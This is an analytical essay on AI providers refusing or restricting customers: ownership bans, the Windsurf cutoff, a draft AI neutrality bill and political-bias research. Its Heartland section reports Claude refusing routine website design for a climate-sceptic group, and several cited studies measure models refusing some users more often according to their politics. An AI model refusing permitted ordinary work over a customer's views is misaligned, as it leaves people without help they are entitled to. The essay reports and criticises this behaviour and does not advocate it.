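One of Anthropic's exclusions is based on who owns the customer rather than what the customer does. Its terms already barred use from certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. That includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

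An accounting firm in Singapore would lose access if a Chinese manufacturer owned 60% of it, even if the firm had only ever asked for help with spreadsheets. This is a broad form of what Sitaraman calls an entity ban.

Anthropic's main argument is that a customer's past conduct is a poor guide to the risk, because Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. This is a serious argument for excluding some customers, such as a firm that could pass on technical knowledge to a military laboratory, but a much weaker one for excluding the accountants. Anthropic also worried that such companies could use its models to help train their own and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. This second concern is about commercial and national advantage, and it would apply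 even to a Chinese rival with no military ties.

The 50% ownership line is precise but does not measure risk. A bank-style duty to judge each customer individually would require Anthropic to say what danger each subsidiary poses, and many pose very little. Anthropic could reply that it has no practical way to investigate thousands of foreign owners, and that a simple rule is harder to evade. American legislators are unlikely to demand individual assessments for these subsidiaries, since the draft statute by Ramzanali and Rajan already exempts companies controlled by foreign adversaries.

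When OpenAI cut off Cursor because of its new owner, SpaceX, it cited past conduct, which SpaceX could dispute. The accountants in Singapore can dispute only the ownership figures. If those figures are right, the accountants will have to find a new owner or use another model.

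## The first access disputes and the neutrality proposal, 2025 to early 2026

In May 2025 a small Christian nonprofit sued OpenAI over a discount of $5 per user per month. About two weeks later Windsurf, an AI coding start-up, announced that Anthropic was cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. The nonprofit could rely on a state civil rights law, but Windsurf had no comparable protection. In January 2026 Ramzanali and Rajan used the Windsurf cutoff to argue for a law that would provide it.

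### Holy Sexuality and the nonprofit discount

Holy Sexuality, a nonprofit based in Texas, sells a video course on biblical teaching about sex and marriage. Its founder, Christopher Yuan, is its only employee. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, filed on its behalf, Yuan applied in February 2025 for OpenAI's nonprofit discount on a ChatGPT team subscription. He wanted to use ChatGPT partly to translate the course into Chinese and Spanish. In March OpenAI turned him down, saying that "academic, medical, religious, or governmental institutions are not eligible". Yuan could still buy the subscription, but at $25 per user per month instead of $20.

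The lawsuit relied on California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, a public accommodations law that entitles people in the state to "full and equal" treatment from businesses regardless of religion and certain other traits. Holy Sexuality expected to have six users for ten years, so the lost discount came to about $3,600. The Act makes even small claims worth bringing, because a winning customer can recover at least $4,000 for each offence, plus legal fees, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights at California Businesses* (2025).

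Holy Sexuality seems to have had a good case. According to the department's guidance, courts have generally rejected discounts that disadvantage a group the Act lists, including "ladies' nights" at bars. OpenAI could have answered that it had nothing against religion and had simply limited the discount to certain types of charity, since it also excluded universities and hospitals. But bars that hold ladies' nights usually have nothing against men either. The test under the Act is whether the business treated customers differently because of a listed trait, and OpenAI's policy named religion.

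No court ruled on the question. In July 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom's *OpenAI about-face* (2025) announced that OpenAI had agreed to give Holy Sexuality the discount and remove the exclusion of religious groups from its policy. Holy Sexuality then dropped the case permanently, with each side paying its own costs. OpenAI never filed an answer to the complaint and did not respond to questions from the Times of San Diego. By July 2026, OpenAI's help page for nonprofits no longer listed any excluded types of institution, although an outside company still checked each applicant.

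The settlement changed OpenAI's published policy for every religious nonprofit, but it set no precedent. It is also weak evidence that the old policy was illegal, because defending even a strong case would have cost OpenAI far more than $3,600. The software company Asana had settled a similar claim by Holy Sexuality that April, granting a 50% discount and revising its policy, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Christian nonprofit takes on OpenAI*. The two quick settlements suggest that companies see little to gain from defending a written exclusion of religious customers in California.

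### Whom the Unruh Act leaves out

The Act lists 14 traits, including race, sex, religion, disability, sexual orientation, citizenship and immigration status. It does not list occupation, industry or political opinion. California courts once read the list as examples. In *Marina Point v. Wolfson* (1982), the California Supreme Court said that a business could not exclude well-behaved people because it expected trouble from their group, and the court mentioned occupation and political affiliation as well as race. A gun shop refused service because of its industry could have cited that decision.

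Nine years later, the California Supreme Court narrowed its view considerably in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV*, which requires a customer to prove intentional discrimination. Showing that a policy affects one group more than another is not enough. Suppose an AI company stopped all its customers from producing material against same-sex marriage. The ban would mostly affect religious groups, but a church would have to prove that the company meant to exclude those groups because of their religion.

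The case closest to the gun shop's is the California Court of Appeal's *White v. Block* (2022). Block, then called Square, processes card payments for small businesses. Its terms barred payments connected with bankruptcy lawyers, firearms sales, betting and adult entertainment. Robert White, a bankruptcy lawyer, read the terms on Block's website every day for several years without signing up, then sued, seeking a penalty for each of more than 1,200 visits.

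White lost without a trial. The court held that Block was objecting to a type of transaction, not a personal characteristic, since a bankruptcy lawyer could use the service for other work. It also found that the ban was reasonably related to Block's business, because bankruptcy payments carry a higher risk of disputes. White argued that the ban covered many safe payments. The court was willing to assume that he was right but would not second-guess the company's judgement about risk. Its opinion is unpublished, so other California courts generally may not rely on it, but it applies *Harris* straightforwardly.

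An AI company could defend a ban on writing firearms advertisements with the same argument. Closing the gun shop's account altogether would be harder to defend, because a shop that can't even get help with its payroll is losing service over its trade. The court in *White* left open whether the Act ever protects occupation, and it quoted an earlier ruling that a restaurant may not refuse police officers merely for being police officers. The shop would probably still lose, because under *Harris* businesses may adopt policies to protect their reputations, a consideration that the OCC has removed from its supervision of banks.

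Payday lenders, casinos and adult publishers are in much the same position as the gun shop. So is a company that an AI provider cuts off because the two compete.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf's coding tool let programmers choose among models from several developers, and Claude was one of the most popular. Anthropic had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, so it was both Windsurf's supplier and its competitor. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

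Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would withdraw nearly all direct access to three Claude models within five days. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf first issued before Cognition acquired it, said Windsurf had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other companies that hosted Claude. It also required users on its free plan to supply their own Anthropic key to use the models, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some frustrated users left for competing tools, according to Ramzanali and Rajan.

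Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that the company preferred to serve customers who would stay with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that he also said computing capacity was short. Neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed the reported takeover, and Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

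Critics saw an attempt to weaken a competitor of Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was selling Claude Code to the same programmers and businesses that Windsurf wanted. It also notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build "a competing product or service". Google and OpenAI have narrower terms, aimed at customers who develop competing models. Read literally, Anthropic's clause could cover almost any coding tool built on Claude, and perhaps legal and financial software now that Anthropic sells products in those fields.

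Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and in July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive. On July 14 Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, announced it was buying the rest of the company. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Anthropic's newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf and its new owner both competed with Claude Code, so Anthropic would have had little reason to restore access if it had mainly wanted to hurt rival coding tools. Other coding tools, including Cursor and Devin, seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 while Windsurf did not, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic may really have been short of computing capacity, but it evidently chose to restrict Windsurf rather than those other tools.

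That makes Anthropic's motive less predatory than some critics supposed, but still competitive. Anthropic did not want to supply OpenAI, and Windsurf lost service over a sale that never happened. In August 2025 Anthropic also cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. A year later, OpenAI moved to cut off Cursor because SpaceX had bought it. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date about eleven weeks away, and that much notice would have made the loss of service much easier for Windsurf.

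Antitrust law offers little help to a customer like Windsurf. American companies may generally choose whom they deal with, and even a monopolist usually has no duty to supply its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon had given competing telephone companies poor access to its network. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment and that courts are bad at setting its terms. He added that a regulator was already supervising access to the network. Abrams (2025), in *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal*, argues that courts cite the case too readily where no regulator supervises access. No regulator does so for AI models, but Scalia's concerns about investment and the competence of courts still apply. Windsurf would also have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, or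 a dangerous probability of gaining it, and Anthropic then had about a third of the business market.

### The AI Neutrality bill, clause by clause

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to fill this gap. They say the Federal Trade Commission could try to write a similar rule under its existing powers, but they expect a lawsuit would follow. States could also act, as California did when it passed its own net neutrality law. Their draft statute has one general prohibition, followed by specific bans, publication duties and exceptions.

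The general clause bans unreasonable discrimination among "similarly situated customers". It also forbids giving any person or class of persons an "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage". Providers could still charge more for faster or better service if the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably.

The draft's wording comes from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, but the changes matter for refused industries. The draft compares customers rather than services, and it omits section 202's ban on subjecting a class of persons to unreasonable "prejudice or disadvantage". It also has no equivalent of the neighbouring section that requires carriers to provide service on reasonable request, so it is a rule about equal treatment and not a duty to serve.

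A further clause bars a provider from favouring customers that it owns, invests in or has a partnership with. Anthropic would have to treat an independent coding tool as fairly as one in which it held shares. OpenAI's investment fund has backed Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that OpenAI now has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups, and no current law stops it from doing so.

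The draft then bans several specific practices:

- bundling a model with products the customer doesn't need in order to use it;
- favouring affiliated companies when computing capacity is short;
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once;
- using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

The ban on favouring affiliates could be the most demanding of these, because it would stop a provider from putting its own products ahead of outside customers during a shortage.

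Providers would also have to publish their prices, their rules on service quality and their "policies related to denial of service". This would help a software maker find out, before building on a model, whether the provider will accept its customers. But the provider would not have to explain an individual refusal or hear an appeal, and it could comply by publishing a sentence saying that it does not serve gun retailers.

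The exceptions cover foreign adversaries, sanctioned firms, and entities on other federal lists, including lists of those identified as national security or law enforcement risks. A federal agency could therefore remove a customer's protection by adding the customer to one of these lists. The draft also says that nothing in it requires a provider to obstruct compliance with the law.

The exception for fraud and security needs redrafting. The draft states that nothing in it shall require a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this frees providers from any duty to fight fraud, but the aim was surely to let them refuse fraudsters. A provider could still argue that cutting off a fraudster is reasonable under the general clause. The draft has no separate exception for withholding dangerous capabilities from law-abiding customers,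 so a provider would have to defend those restrictions as reasonable too.

The definitions are broad. A foundation model is any AI component offered to others that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, so a spam filter would qualify. The draft sets no minimum size, so a start-up with one small model would have the same duties as Google, even though the case for the draft rests on the power of a few dominant companies. By contrast, the OCC's 2021 rule and Texas's social media law were both aimed at large companies.

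Windsurf would have had a strong claim under this draft. Cursor and Devin were obvious comparisons, since they sold similar products to similar users and seemed to have the access that Windsurf lacked. Anthropic would have replied that a company about to join OpenAI is not similarly situated to an independent one. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend that reply to fail, but they don't state this in the draft.

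### The gun retailer under the bill

Suppose a provider's policy excludes all firearms retailers, and our gun shop complains under the draft statute. The shop's first difficulty is that the general clause protects "customers". Ramzanali and Rajan say in their paper that they mean to protect potential customers too, but a provider could argue that a shop it turned away at sign-up never became a customer. If the shop uses AI through its stock-control software, the provider's customer is the software maker.

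The gun shop would then have to show that it is similarly situated to, for example, a hardware shop. This would be easier if the agency compared the services they want, because both shops would send similar requests for stock lists, at the same cost to the provider. Public utilities have traditionally grouped customers this way, by features such as how much electricity they use and when, and would not put a gun shop in a separate class because of what it sells. But the provider would argue that selling guns is itself a relevant difference, and the draft doesn't rule that out.

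The shop could also argue that serving every other kind of retailer gives those retailers an undue preference as a class. But this is a strained way to describe excluding one trade, and the missing words about "prejudice or disadvantage" would have fitted much better.

Finally, the shop would have to show that the refusal was unreasonable. Ramzanali and Rajan wrote the draft to stop providers from choosing which companies succeed in markets where the providers have a financial interest. An AI provider doesn't sell guns and gains no market by refusing gun shops, so an agency that read the statute in light of its purpose might decide that Congress wasn't trying to prevent such refusals. The executive order on banking, by contrast, explicitly forbids refusals based on lawful business activities.

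The draft would probably not overturn a consistent ban on the industry. It would help the small shop more if the provider made exceptions. If a national sporting goods chain had negotiated a private contract to use the model for its gun counters, the shop could cite the chain as a similarly situated customer, and the provider would have to explain why it treated them differently.

### Whether access is essential

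Ramzanali and Wheeler justify neutrality by calling AI models "the essential infrastructure of the 21st century". *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, published by Vipra and Korinek in 2023, makes a more careful argument that starts with costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so a provider's average cost falls as it grows and a large provider can undercut a small one. Scarce chips, data and talent also keep new companies out. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected strong competition among less capable models.

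They argue for a nondiscrimination rule because a market with one or two sellers won't protect a business that is shut out. They cite American utility law, which requires utilities to charge similar customers similar prices for similar service. For providers that run app stores, they suggest borrowing the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something its competitors cannot do without.

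A federal appeals court set out the usual version of that doctrine in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). A plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot practically duplicate it, that the monopolist denied access, and that sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine, and a gun shop could not use it against an AI company because the two do not compete. Still, the questions about control and duplication are a sensible test of whether access to a provider is essential.

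No provider controls the market at present. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its figures need checking against others. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, used a different method and put OpenAI well ahead, with about 56% of large companies' spending. The surveys disagree about who leads, but in both, a few companies receive most of the spending.

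Ramzanali and Rajan write that businesses spent $37 billion on access to models in 2025, which probably overstates the size of the market. The figure appears to be Menlo's total for all business spending on generative AI, more than half of which went to applications.

The ranking has also changed quickly. OpenAI had half of the business market at the end of 2023 but a quarter by mid-2025, according to an earlier report from Menlo Ventures (2025) that measured usage instead of spending. So far, this is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies could be just as harmful, because whichever company leads for a few months can use its position to win lasting control of other markets. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for coding tools, whose users quickly notice when a competitor has a better model, but much less so for a shop that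 uses a model to write product descriptions.

A business that loses access can also switch models. Brookings argues that refusing to supply a rival works only if the rival has no other supplier, and that the leading models are now similar enough at coding for developers to switch. Windsurf's experience partly supports this. The company promoted a Google model within days and survived, but it lost users. Software makers usually write their instructions for a particular model and test the results, so changing models means repeating some of that work. This is a nuisance with a few months' notice, but with only five days' notice it may interrupt service. For these customers, a legal right to reasonable notice might be worth nearly as much as a right to keep their access.

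### Open-weight models as a substitute

If all the large providers refused a customer, it could still download an open-weight model, and those models have improved greatly. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

That estimate may somewhat understate the gap, which depends on which tests researchers use. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to everyday work.

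Whether a delay of four months, or even ten, matters depends on the customer. The best closed models of early 2026 could already write a stock list or a rifle advertisement, so an open model at that level would serve the gun shop well. The newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that open models become a cheap alternative once they can do a given task, while the best closed models keep adding more valuable tasks that open ones can't yet do. A coding start-up competes on those tasks, so it could lose its customers if it went a few months without a model that can do them.

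Open models also have practical limits. A small shop won't run a large model on its own computers, so it needs a hosting company or a software maker, and either could refuse to serve it. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some American businesses can't use them because their customers prohibit it. The supply of open models also depends on developers continuing to release their best ones.

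AI may be close to essential for the gun shop, but no single provider is. The shop would need providers to have a duty to serve it only if all the large ones refused it and no one would host an open model for it. That has not happened, and Anthropic's current policy apparently allows a licensed gun retailer to use its models, even for advertising.

### Objections to a duty to deal

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, make the general economic case for waiting. They find strong competition in AI, with low barriers to entry, heavy investment and great uncertainty about which products will succeed. They advise European authorities to be cautious about acting before harm occurs and to judge conduct case by case, since a company that promotes its own products may be helping customers find something useful. Amazon and Microsoft were among the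 organisations that supported the project, though Meyers and Bourreau say the views are their own.

They also write that the competition problems authorities had identified concerned how the market might develop, not past conduct. Windsurf lost its access a month before their report came out. The episode shows that the risk is more than hypothetical, though a single case that ended within weeks doesn't prove that the market is failing. The European Commission has nonetheless decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, to generative AI services.

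Scarcity is a harder problem for supporters of a duty. A telephone company could usually connect one more call at almost no cost, but AI providers have at times lacked enough chips to serve every customer. When capacity is short, a duty to supply one customer leaves less for another, and a regulator would have to judge whether the provider divided its capacity fairly. Shortages also slightly weaken Vipra and Korinek's comparison with utilities, because serving an extra customer costs little only when there is spare capacity. But utilities face shortages too, and regulators have long experience with rules for rationing supply.

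A provider may also have a good reason not to supply a rival developer, which can use a model's answers to train its own. The draft bill has no clause about this. Anthropic would have to argue that OpenAI is not similarly situated to ordinary customers, or that refusing it is reasonable. If Anthropic lost, it would have to sell OpenAI access to Claude. That could reduce the reward for building a better model, which was Scalia's worry about forced sharing. A legislature could address this concern by letting providers refuse companies that develop competing models, while protecting those that only build applications. That rule would have protected Windsurf as long as OpenAI did not own it.

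These objections are weak arguments against serving a gun shop. The shop uses little computing capacity, won't train a rival model, and would be a paying customer. A provider that wanted to refuse it would have to rely on its freedom to choose its customers or on its objection to what they sell.

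## Refusals based on political viewpoint, 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, reported that Anthropic's Claude had refused to help with one of its websites. The work was routine, and the refusal was apparently based on Heartland's views. Anthropic had not closed Heartland's account or cited a contract clause. Researchers have tried since 2025 to measure how often models treat one political side worse than the other, and governments have started to demand equal treatment, but there is little agreement about what that would be.

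### The Heartland exchange

Donald Kendal, who directs Heartland's Emerging Issues Center, described the incident in an opinion article for Blaze Media. A colleague was using Claude to build a conference site, climate-conferences.com, and asked how to make Heartland's branding more prominent. Claude reportedly answered that Heartland was known for "promoting climate change denial" and that it would not improve the presentation of such content, "even as a design task", because this would make misinformation "more polished and persuasive". It also offered to help if it had misread the site's purpose.

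Kendal notes that the request involved no fabricated data, fraud or threats, and compares Claude's refusal to a power company cutting off a newspaper whose editorials it dislikes. The comparison overstates what happened, because Claude had apparently been helping with the site until then, so Heartland lost help with one task, not access to Claude.

A single exchange like this can show little more than that a model once gave a certain answer. Kendal heard about it from the colleague, quoted the reply without publishing the whole conversation, and did not name the version of Claude. The reply refers to "context", so earlier messages may have influenced it. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to reproduce the refusal. Someone could easily try by sending the same request 50 times with Heartland's name in it and 50 times with an environmental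 group's, then counting the refusals.

The story is still plausible, because Anthropic's usage policy still forbids misleading information about science, and a model could easily stretch that rule to cover a logo. But in the same year, Nalven (2026), writing on a blog popular with climate sceptics, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced articulate "climate realism" when given alternative sources. If both accounts are accurate, one Claude model wrote the sceptics' argument while another refused to make a logo for their website. We would need data on how often models refuse such requests to know which response is typical.

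### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test that other researchers have most often reused. The test gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and another defending the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from essays to jokes. A pair passes as even-handed if the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with evidence of similar strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

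Two Claude models scored 94% and 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Refusals were uncommon, at 3% and 5% for the Claude models, close to zero for Grok, and 9% for Llama.

Anthropic did not break those refusals down by political side, which is the figure needed to judge whether they depended on viewpoint. The 1,350 pairs contain 2,700 requests, so a 5% refusal rate means about 135 refusals. These could be split evenly between the two sides, or they could all fall on one side, which would then be refused 10% of the time. The even-handedness score should reflect most of such a gap, but it would not show which side was refused more often.

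The scores have two further limits for business customers. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions from its own chat service, which tell the model to be politically balanced, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any instructions. Companies that use Claude through the API don't have to include Anthropic's instructions. The graders also disagreed about polite evasion. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, which Heartland's colleague would probably not have counted as help.

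The newer results look much the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also says that three outside organisations, including a free speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, were reviewing how the models handle freedom of expression.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with five questions on each of 100 topics, worded from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 checked each answer for five faults, including giving the model's own political opinions and covering only one side. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

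One of the five faults is a political refusal, which OpenAI defines as declining without a valid justification under its own published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI therefore doesn't count refusals that those rules allow. It says political refusals were rare but gives no percentage for either side. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

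### What outside researchers have measured

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran the prompts Anthropic had released on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, close to what Anthropic had found for their predecessors. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, though Anthropic had given an earlier Grok 96%. The model, the settings and the grader had all changed, so it is hard to say how much of that fall is real.

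Phan and colleagues also wrote their own test, with 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan. They asked models to praise and to criticise each subject. GPT-5.5 gave ten headings of faults when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to help with "a blanket attack" on any religion and offered a shorter, more guarded list. A user who saw only one of these answers would probably find nothing odd in it.

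Other researchers have kept the question the same and changed who asks it. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, took questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia and put a short biography of an invented user in front of each. They used 2,700 biographies, varying politics, race, gender, age and education. Three models refused often enough, and unevenly enough, for the user's politics to show:

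| Model | Liberal user refused | Neutral user refused | Conservative user refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

This is the clearest evidence that some models refuse conservatives more often, but not every model does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time and showed no gap of five percentage points or more for any trait. The topic also mattered far more than the user's politics. Claude Haiku refused 72% of the questions about abortion and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. These figures are for first attempts. Some refused questions got an answer when the researchers sent them again, which is another reason not to conclude much from a single refusal.

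*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found a more mixed pattern. Timoneda registered his plan in advance and ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models graded the answers, and a human coder checked a sample.

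On abortion, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position 7% of the time, and Google's Gemma 4 always declined. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral declined more often with conservatives. The gap between strong conservatives and strong liberals was roughly 12 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and 24 for Mistral. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 answered strong conservatives 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else.

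That last result shows that Claude treated users differently according to their politics, which a company that promises even-handedness would presumably want to fix. It shouldn't be read as favouritism, though, because Timoneda counts it as a refusal when a model sets out both sides without giving its own view, which is what Anthropic says it wants Claude to do. The conservatives who got an answer also didn't always get a welcome one, since some of Claude's answers supported abortion rights.

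Two careful studies from the same month reached opposite conclusions about which political side Claude refuses more. They tested different Claude models on different tasks, so both may be right. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the question, though across all the systems tested, conservatives were refused more often than liberals in more cases than the reverse.

Much of the public argument is about the slant of models' answers rather than refusals. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers, and even Grok leaned left on average. Slant matters to readers, but a model that leans left can still write whatever a conservative customer asks for.

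Political slant is also hard to measure. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models' answers shifted well to the right when the user was described as a conservative Republican, but hardly changed when the user was described as progressive. One interpretation is that the models' default answers were already tailored to agree with a presumed left-leaning researcher. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models that gave left-wing answers on questionnaires took moderate positions when voting on real Swiss referendums.

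None of these tests, which use requests for essays, opinions and survey answers, covers the kind of work Heartland wanted. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model refuses ordinary commercial help, such as web design or bookkeeping, to an organisation whose views it has been trained to regard as false. Most of the tests also start from a blank account. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an exception, in which 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory switched on and then off. The study measured slant, but its design would work equally well for measuring refusals.

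### Three kinds of equal treatment

Suppose a gun rights group and a gun control group each ask a model for a leaflet. The model can accept both requests, work equally hard on both and keep both accurate, because each side has true facts to cite and the disagreement is mostly about values.

Suppose one customer wants an essay arguing that human emissions have caused most of the recent warming, and another wants an essay arguing that they haven't. A model could meet a standard of equal refusal by writing both. If the essays must also be equally persuasive, the second will need selective evidence and will mislead people. If they must be equally accurate, the second will be shorter and full of qualifications, and the customer who requested it will say that the model favoured the other side. The model can meet any one of these standards, and sometimes two, but not all three.

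In Timoneda's results on climate change, models differed in how they responded to sceptics. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answer, in line with the scientific consensus. Gemma gave the consensus view to almost everyone else but took no position with sceptics about half the time. Grok answered everyone, but its answers to sceptics shifted towards their view, and roughly a quarter of those answers called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* had reported similar behaviour earlier. Grok looks fairer than Gemma on refusals alone, but it was the least accurate of the six models.

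The same difficulty comes up outside climate science. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of invented scenarios about international conflicts that differed only in which country did what. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model refused one scenario outright but accepted the other in 18% of cases. In about 22% of cases, which may overlap with the first group, it rejected the premise of only one scenario. The most likely explanation is that the model treated one scenario as less believable, not that it favored a country. Even so, a user who asked about the less believable scenario got a worse answer.

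Making a model more cautious doesn't solve the problem. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude the instructions on political balance that Anthropic publishes, its tone became more equal between the two sides, but its helpfulness fell by about as much. A model that hedges or declines every request is neutral, but it doesn't help customers on either side. They also trained a small model to improve on both measures at once, from 21% to 62% on tone and from 52% to 95% on helpfulness, so some of the trade-off comes from how companies train their models now. However, their training aims for the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, which may be wrong on a factual question.

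Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose asking the public instead. They define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues. A short answer with one paragraph for each side came out best most often, and the average gap in approval between the two sides was below five percentage points. People approved of it only slightly less (under 10%) than they did of an answer that simply agreed with them.

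This definition is better than most, because it would count a useless refusal as a failure even if it were equally useless to everyone. But Stray and colleagues chose only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. They deliberately left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is warming, because an answer that states a truth can't win equal approval if enough people reject that truth.

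Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group that represented Holy Sexuality against OpenAI, advises companies to drop any rule that bans particular views on a topic. Its *Preventing Viewpoint Based Discrimination in Product/Service Policies* names climate change as one such topic, and gives Google's refusal to carry advertisements that contradict the scientific consensus on climate as an example of a bad policy. This standard is clear and easy to apply, but a company could not defend a ban by showing that the banned view is false, so vaccine myths would get the same protection as opinions about taxes.

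*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest will lean left. Many conservatives would dispute that avoiding harm and telling the truth are distinctively left-wing values, and if they are right, the argument fails.

Most of what a business buys doesn't raise this problem. A bigger logo, a working contact form and a set of accounts contain no claims about the climate. Claude's reported reason for refusing Heartland was that good design would help a false message spread, but the same reasoning would justify refusing unrelated help, such as fixing a printer. A provider that wants to avoid writing falsehoods can decline the false text and still do the design. Anthropic says it wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints if asked and to stay factually accurate, which implies roughly the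 same approach.

### What governments have asked for

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful, giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma.

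The choice of example is a political judgement. The administration's supporters would say that models had been distorted in that direction, and the order mentions an image generator that had changed the race of historical figures. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would push AI to the right. The order's two conditions can also conflict. An official who read about the Heartland exchange could praise Claude for putting science first or fault it for taking sides.

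In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply the order by writing the two principles into contracts, asking suppliers for documents such as their usage policies, and making sure that users could report biased answers. The General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, has since drafted its own contract clause. These rules protect the government as a customer, but they don't help Heartland because they don't cover whom a company must serve or how it must treat private users.

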